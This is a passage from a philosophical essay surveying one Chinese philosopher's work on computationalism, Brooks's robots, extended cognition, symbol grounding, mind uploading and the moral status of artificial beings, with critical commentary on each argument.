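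These are general objections, not answers to Li by name, and the same holds for the Chinese criticism that Ren and Hu report. In 2003 Liu Xiaoli (刘晓力) published 计算主义质疑 ("Computationalism Questioned") in *Philosophical Research*, the journal that carried Li's article of March 2004. As Ren and Hu summarize it, Liu finds three limits in the computational programme:

- People rely on a vast and open-ended stock of background knowledge, most of which no system can derive by symbolic logic.
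- The brain is too complex for existing models to reproduce the human mind.
- Machines adapt, learn and interact with their surroundings poorly.

Liu's point about background knowledge was a good criticism of programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. It is much weaker against computation in general, since language models are also programs and have picked up a great deal of such knowledge from text. Liu also lists emergence among the features of consciousness that go beyond algorithms, but Li's work on artificial life includes gliders and flocks, which emerge from algorithms. These examples don't address intentionality, the way a thought is about something, which is also on Liu's list.

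Ren and Hu defend the programme but concede that computationalists have avoided consciousness and emotion and have neglected the differences between machine and biological intelligence. Wang raises a more recent Chinese objection in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, arguing that consciousness depends on energy-dissipating processes in a particular physical system, so copying an abstract structure cannot recreate it. If Wang is right, computationalism about experience fails no matter how well a program imitates a brain.

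Li evidently took such problems seriously enough to write *Computationalism and Its Main Difficulties* (2016). The title doesn't show whether he thought any of the difficulties were fatal, since defenders of a theory write about its difficulties as often as people who have given it up.

### Brooks's robots

Li had begun writing about a rival approach to intelligence much earlier, in *人工智能的新範式* ("The New Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence", August 2003), which describes the robots that Rodney Brooks built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Earlier robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned from the model and then acted. Brooks cut this to sensing and acting. He thought a complete internal model of the outside world was hard to build and unnecessary for behaviour.

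Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture. It stacks simple behaviours in layers that run at the same time, and one behaviour can take control from another when conditions require it. The first such robot, Allen, had one layer for avoiding obstacles, one for wandering at random and one for heading to distant places. Herbert, with 24 small processors and 30 infrared sensors, moved around the laboratory picking up soda cans.

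The best illustration is Genghis, a six-legged robot resembling a cockroach. Each leg had its own controller and a few simple rules. Once Genghis could walk, Brooks's team added sensors for the tilt of the body and the force on the legs, and new behaviours that used them, but left the old behaviours almost unchanged. Genghis could then cross rough ground and climb over a telephone directory, though nobody had programmed it to handle one.

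Li also reports that some critics said insects are easy to imitate and that we can learn nothing about human intelligence from them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the laboratory where Brooks worked, complained that Brooks's robots had no way to handle abstract categories such as time or physical objects. Brooks responded with Cog, a humanoid robot with a torso, arms and a head, which he hoped would reach the intelligence of a two-year-old. Li thinks the dispute must finally be settled by experience, but judges that Brooks had so far achieved more in robotics than the traditional approach had. He bases this judgment partly on Brooks's having become director of MIT's AI laboratory, although that is better evidence that Brooks was influential than that he was right.

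None of this refutes computationalism. Li compares the robot's behaviour to a huge finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one and the input. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when it receives a coin and locks again when pushed. Such a machine computes without an inner map of the world. Li also quotes Brooks as planning to base all of Cog's intelligence on computation over sensory information. Brooks had given up central models, which matters a great deal to theorists like Pylyshyn, who think of cognition as computation over representations, but Li's wider claim does not require representations.

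Another of Brooks's principles is harder to fit with that claim. Li reports Brooks's view that a robot's intelligence comes partly from its computing engine, but also from its surroundings, the conversion of signals in its sensors and its interaction with the world. If so, computation in the robot is not the whole essence of its intelligence. Li published this five months before *Towards Computationalism* and returned to Brooks in a 2007 article on intelligence without representation. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Am I a machine?* (2019), Brooks eventually went much further and came to think that the computational metaphor has exhausted its usefulness and that its overuse is harming science.

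### Cognition beyond the skull

Li's later theory of mind centres on interaction. He set it out in the book *Transcranial Theory of Cognition* (2018) and in a 2019 paper that PhilPeople lists as *Transcranial Theory of Mind*. "Transcranial" means reaching beyond the skull. Li combines five views of cognition, as embodied (shaped by the body), embedded (supported by the surroundings), enacted (carried out through action), extended (partly located in tools) and situated (tied to a particular setting). He argues that all five allow cognitive processes to cross the boundary of the brain, so one theory can unite them.

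They probably do not all agree on this. Suppose somebody multiplies two long numbers on paper. On the extended view, the paper and the marks are part of the thinking. Someone who holds only the embedded view can say that all the thinking takes place in the brain and that the paper makes it easier. The two sides agree that the paper matters but disagree about the point that Li treats as common ground.

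The new approaches are also in some tension with computationalism. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, a survey of the first four approaches, explain that those four developed in opposition to the view that the brain alone realizes the essential features of cognition. In the standard version of that older view, they say, neural processes do this by computing. Li likewise contrasts the new approaches with the traditional computational theory of cognition.

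But that theory makes two claims, that cognition is computation and that it takes place in the brain, and one can reject the second and keep the first. A person multiplying on paper follows an algorithm and writes some of its intermediate results on the page. Turing modelled his machine on such a person. The extended approach is therefore compatible with computationalism, but the enacted approach is less so, because many of its supporters deny that cognition is computation.

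Li probably kept both views and changed his account of where cognition happens. He calls the transcranial theory an extension of traditional cognitive science, although the paper's subtitle calls it a revolution. He was still defending strong artificial life in 2018 and an informational definition of life in 2019, so he had not abandoned the computational approach to life. The claim that everything in the universe computes would make the two views trivially compatible, because a brain, a hand and a sheet of paper would all compute. But a stone would compute too, so computation could not explain why the brain, hand and paper together can multiply long numbers and a stone cannot.

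## Machine understanding, consciousness and ethics, 2003–2026

Unlike a person multiplying on paper, a computer seems able to carry out the steps without knowing what the numerals stand for. Li and Haohao Mao (2022) take up this difficulty in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It*, where they ask how symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself. Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

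### The Chinese Room and the zebra

The problem grew out of a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules call for. The answers could be as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook, do all the work from memory and still not understand Chinese.

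Harnad compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more characters. His way out was to tie some symbols to perception. Li and Mao describe his three layers:

- Iconic representations are the projections of objects on the senses, such as the many shapes that an apple casts on the retina.
- Categorical representations are the features that those projections share, such as an apple's colour and rough roundness. The names of the categories are the basic symbols.
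- Symbolic representations combine basic symbols. "Zebra", for example, combines "horse" and "stripes".

Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can therefore understand "zebra" without having seen one. The definitions are no longer circular, because they end in things the system has perceived.

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi set a severe test for such proposals, the "zero semantical commitment condition". Designers may give a machine sensors and learning procedures, but they may not build meanings in or load them from outside. Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to eight proposed solutions, and all fail.

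To test Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC, with a camera and neural networks, that has to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If people choose the networks' training examples, the category comes from them. If the networks look for patterns without correction, they still need built-in biases about which features count, and people have to check whether the resulting groups make sense. PERC can't learn from the pictures alone that a horse's four legs matter more than its white coat. Adding more robots doesn't help either. Paul Vogt had robots build a shared vocabulary through guessing games, but Taddeo and Floridi object that the games depend on symbols that already have meaning. They compare this to giving the Chinese–Chinese dictionary to several learners instead of one.

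The condition is probably too strict. Children are born with nervous systems that favour some features over others, and they learn words from adults who already know what the words mean. If inborn biases and teaching disqualify PERC, they seem to disqualify children too. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that a child's biases are not meanings, but PERC's designers could say the same about its biases.

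### Meaning without consciousness

Harnad came to doubt that grounding was enough for meaning. In 1990 he wrote that if a system passed his tests, its symbols would have meanings of their own. By 2007 he held that even a robot that could do everything a person does might have grounded symbols without meaning, because meaning is linked to consciousness. Li and Mao call this "Harnad's Paradox", but it looks more like a change of mind. Harnad had already said in 1993 that he was "merely betting" that such a robot would have a mind.

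Vincent Müller and others responded by dividing the grounding problem in two, as Chalmers had done with consciousness. For Chalmers, the easy problems are to explain what a mind does, such as telling objects apart, and the hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience. In their version, the easy problem is how a machine connects its symbols to things, and the hard problem is how the symbols come to mean anything to the machine. Li and Mao reject the division, arguing that people could add to the hard problem whatever present theories of consciousness fail to explain, which would make the grounding problem unsolvable.

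This is a good reason to dislike the division but a weak reason to think it mistaken, since some problems may be that hard. Li and Mao need an account of meaning that doesn't rest on experience, which they look for in the last part of the paper. They treat grounding as the general problem of how an AI system can have intentionality, or states that are about something. They then deny that any states have intrinsic intentionality, or are about things in their own right, and turn to theories that explain meaning by natural processes.

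Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, whom Li and Mao cite, developed the best-known theory of this kind, teleosemantics. Frogs evolved a visual system that makes them snap at small, dark, moving things because such things fed their ancestors. On this theory, the signal in a frog's brain means something like "food", and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The signal gets its meaning from a history of selection, whether or not the frog is conscious of anything. But no interpreter has to assign that meaning, so Millikan keeps part of what people usually call intrinsic intentionality. Daniel Dennett, whom Li and Mao also cite, rejects intrinsic intentionality more thoroughly.

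Evolutionary robotics would give machines a similar history. In a 1996 experiment that Li and Mao cite, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a neural network on a real wheeled robot with a limited battery. The robot began returning regularly to its charger, using an internal map that nobody had designed. A state of that map could be about the charger, because selection kept it for guiding the robot there. The experimenters still chose which behaviour to reward, so Taddeo and Floridi might say that the meaning came from outside. Searle would say that the map means nothing to the robot. Li and Mao can reply that no further kind of meaning exists, but this implies that people don't have it either, a claim that needs a good deal of argument.

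The publisher printed the reviewers' reports with the paper. One reviewer of an earlier version found no new insight in it and thought that Li and Mao had misread Harnad. They had seen a contradiction between saying that people program AI and saying that programs can have intrinsic intentionality. The reviewer pointed out that the two claims conflict only if nothing programmed can have intrinsic intentionality, which Harnad never accepted. The reviewer also complained that they had overlooked teleosemantics. Another reviewer noted that the earlier version favoured two candidates, one of them phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that meaning comes from experience. The proposal therefore seems to have changed a great deal before publication.

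A third reviewer objected to starting from computational models at all, and recommended the work of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The reviewer thought that feeling and consciousness rest on every organism's effort to keep itself going. Critics of digital life similarly say that Tierra lacks the constant work of metabolism. Li and Mao replied that they had now read and discussed Deacon, but that the problem belongs to computing, since the symbols people use "obviously have meanings". This fits badly with their own proposal, because if no meaning is intrinsic, human words need explaining as much as a robot's symbols do.

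### Simulating a brain and replacing it

Even if a machine's symbols can have meaning without experience, the machine might also have experiences. Li approached this possibility through mind uploading, which means moving a person's mind out of the biological brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to do it: scan the brain and load the result into a computer, or gradually replace the brain's parts. *Mind uploading and its metaphysical foundations*, a 2025 paper by Yong-hong Xia and Li listed on PhilPeople, examines what each method presupposes. According to its abstract, uploading can make people immortal only if it preserves both phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) and personal identity; simulating the brain in a computer then presupposes "role functionalism" about mental states and "ultra-role-functionalism" about identity, while replacing its parts presupposes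 "realizer functionalism".

The abstract doesn't define these terms, but philosophers commonly distinguish role from realizer functionalism. Injury usually causes pain, and pain usually makes people wince and want it to stop. Role functionalists hold that being in pain is being in some state or other with these causes and effects. Realizer functionalists hold that pain is the particular state that has them, which in humans is presumably some activity of neurons.

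A brain simulation keeps none of the neurons. It reproduces only how the brain's states cause one another, so the upload can feel pain only if having states in those causal roles is enough for feeling pain. Role functionalists hold that it is. Someone could accept this and still object that a brain model describes the roles without filling them, just as a simulated fire gives off no heat.

Identity is harder to preserve. The simulation shares no matter with the original brain, so it can be the same person only if a person is just a structure of roles, which is probably what Xia and Li mean by ultra-role-functionalism. But a technician could run the same scan on two computers. The two uploads would start with the same structure, but one could later learn French, or end, without the other doing so. They would be two people, so they could not both be the person who was scanned. A defender might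 say that survival doesn't require identity, but that gives up one of the paper's two conditions for immortality.

In replacement, a surgeon swaps neurons one at a time for devices that receive and send the same signals. The brain keeps working throughout, and each stage grows out of the one before. Most people think a ship can survive the gradual replacement of its planks, and a brain might survive in the same way. Realizer functionalism suits this case because some physical part does each job at every stage, but it doesn't guarantee success. If pain is whatever state does the job, and the surgeon has replaced that state with another, the new state may count as pain and still feel different. Replacement therefore also requires the devices to be the right kind of realizer for experience.

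Gao's *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026), listed on PhilPeople, reverses the surgery by gradually replacing the parts of a silicon system with neurons. Gao argues that keeping the functional organization the same does not guarantee that experience stays the same. The reversal is awkward for anyone who thinks the silicon system felt nothing but the finished brain feels, because experience must then have appeared without any change in organization. But a functionalist can answer that the system was conscious all along.

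Wang Huaping rejects uploading altogether. Wang argues that if the upload lacks consciousness, its continuation is pointless, and if it has consciousness, that consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". The argument works well against scanning, where the upload and the original can exist side by side, but is less convincing against gradual replacement, where Wang has to explain when "me" becomes "it".

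None of this commits Li to the view that uploading would work, because saying that replacement presupposes realizer functionalism only states what must be true for replacement to succeed. Li comes closer to a view on machine minds in a paper with Yang Yu, *Exploration of the Possibility of Multiple Realizability Under the Theory of Psychological Constraints*. Multiple realizability is the idea that different materials can support the same kind of mind. Yang and Li consider historical, physical, neural and physiological constraints and, according to the abstract, tentatively conclude that minds like ours can exist in only a few forms.

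This is much more cautious than Langton's view, reported earlier by Li, that form matters more than matter in life. It also weakens the argument in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, where Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun rely on functionalism and multiple realization to argue that AI could be conscious. But "a few forms" may include silicon. Some of the constraints may also apply only to evolution, since engineers have built propellers, which birds never evolved.

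Li appears to have published no general theory of machine consciousness. Beijing Normal University's list of Li's publications, which stops around 2018, and the later list on PhilPeople include no paper devoted to whether machines can be conscious, though both lists are incomplete.

### The illusion of understanding

Li's most recent work on machine understanding is an article in *Guangdong Social Sciences*, *A Philosophical Examination of the "Illusion of Understanding" in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Illusion of understanding" could mean that AI seems to understand but doesn't, or that people who rely on AI think they understand more than they do. Li's answer to the problem is not clear from the title.

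The linguist Yuan Yulin defends language models against the charge that they only seem to understand. Yuan (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What Exactly Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Get Right?"), argues that they are "Plato's caves" rather than Chinese Rooms. A language model has only descriptions of things, as Plato's prisoners had only shadows, but Yuan thinks it can reconstruct an approximate model of the world from those descriptions. The examples are "table" and "hungry". People write about putting cups on tables and about looking for food when they are hungry, so a model can learn how people deal with both. This is good evidence that the model knows about hunger, but not that it has ever felt hungry, and Harnad would add that it has never seen a table.

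Mathematics is a stricter test than conversation, because a plausible but wrong proof fails. Li noted in 2003 that Kenneth Appel had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with 1,200 hours of work on three computers, which made twenty billion logical judgments. Li took this to show that computers far surpass people at calculation in specialized fields. But people devised the strategy for that proof, and the computers worked through the cases. By 2026 AI systems were also helping to find strategies for proofs of problems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked some of those proofs step by step.

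If understanding a subject means being able to solve new and difficult problems in it, such proofs are strong evidence that AI understands some mathematics, because a system cannot copy a proof that nobody has found before. The proofs don't refute Searle, who already granted that the room's answers could be perfect. He would say that a person could carry out all of the system's computations by hand without learning any mathematics. The proofs also reveal little about Harnad's problem, because people can't see prime numbers as they see horses. A machine could be excellent at number theory even if its word "zebra" had no connection with zebras.

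### What people would owe to artificial beings

In 2003, Li asked what ethical and legal duties people would have towards artificial life that could feel and think, whether they could rightly destroy it, and what duties it would have towards them. He also warned that destructive programs able to evolve could spread through networks and ruin computers around the world, and said that this called for ethical and legal rules. He thought these matters were urgent because curiosity, commerce and military demand would produce ever more advanced artificial life whether people wanted it or not.

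Our duties to such beings, including whether we may destroy them, would depend on their moral status, which means being owed duties for one's own sake. Whether they would owe us anything depends on whether they are moral agents, which can have duties and answer for what they do. A baby has moral status but is not a moral agent. Yang Tongjin (2020) draws the same distinction in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The Continuing Expansion of the Scope of Moral Concern") and says that robot ethics has extended both categories to robots. A program that spreads and does damage need not belong to either category. Its makers and users can have duties to contain it even if it feels and understands nothing, as with an ordinary computer virus. If the program evolves, containing it becomes harder because its descendants may behave in ways the original programmer never foresaw.

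Li's question about destruction concerns beings with feeling and intelligence, so his views on digital life don't imply that deleting it is wrong. Tierra's reaper kills organisms constantly, and even if they are alive, there is no sign that they suffer. Whether it would be wrong to delete a program that could suffer would also depend on identity. Deleting one of two identical copies might destroy nobody if a person were nothing more than a structure of roles, but it would be a killing if each running copy were a separate individual.

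Judging by the two publication lists, Li has not developed answers to these questions. His ethical work is mostly about human beings, and includes articles on cloning, brain imaging and human dignity, and Confucian treatments of birth, death and genetic enhancement. A 2022 paper on head transplants starts from the Confucian view that human beings are the most precious organisms in the world. That ranking of organisms doesn't settle whether an artificial being could matter morally at all.

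The closest he comes to machine ethics is a 2025 chapter, *Automated Vehicles, Privacy Protection, and Ethics*, which compares Western theories with Confucianism. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, automated vehicles collect and temporarily store personal information, driving habits, routes and behavioural cues to operate safely, and storing so much data creates security risks. The chapter treats privacy as a right of the people whose data the car collects, and the abstract does not mention any duties owed to or by the car.

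Other Chinese writers have given definite answers. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, Zhai (2026) argues that consciousness needs both subjective experience and a biological basis, and that AI only manipulates symbols. Part of Zhai's evidence is that particular brain regions correspond to particular mental functions. This shows that human consciousness depends on the brain, but not that all consciousness must. Zhai also says that AI makes no genuine creative breakthroughs, but this is hard to maintain given the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026.

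*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* (2026) rejects moral agency for AI on Marxist grounds. People become moral subjects by transforming the world through material production and by living in the social relations that this creates. AI is a tool outside those relations, and its algorithms and data determine what it does. Treating it as responsible would weaken people's moral judgment and hide the people who hold real power over it. That last worry is reasonable even if one rejects Marxism, since a company could blame its software for its managers' decisions. But the argument concerns only responsibility, so it doesn't settle whether people could have obligations to AI. People have strong obligations to babies, who produce nothing and can't be held responsible for what they do.
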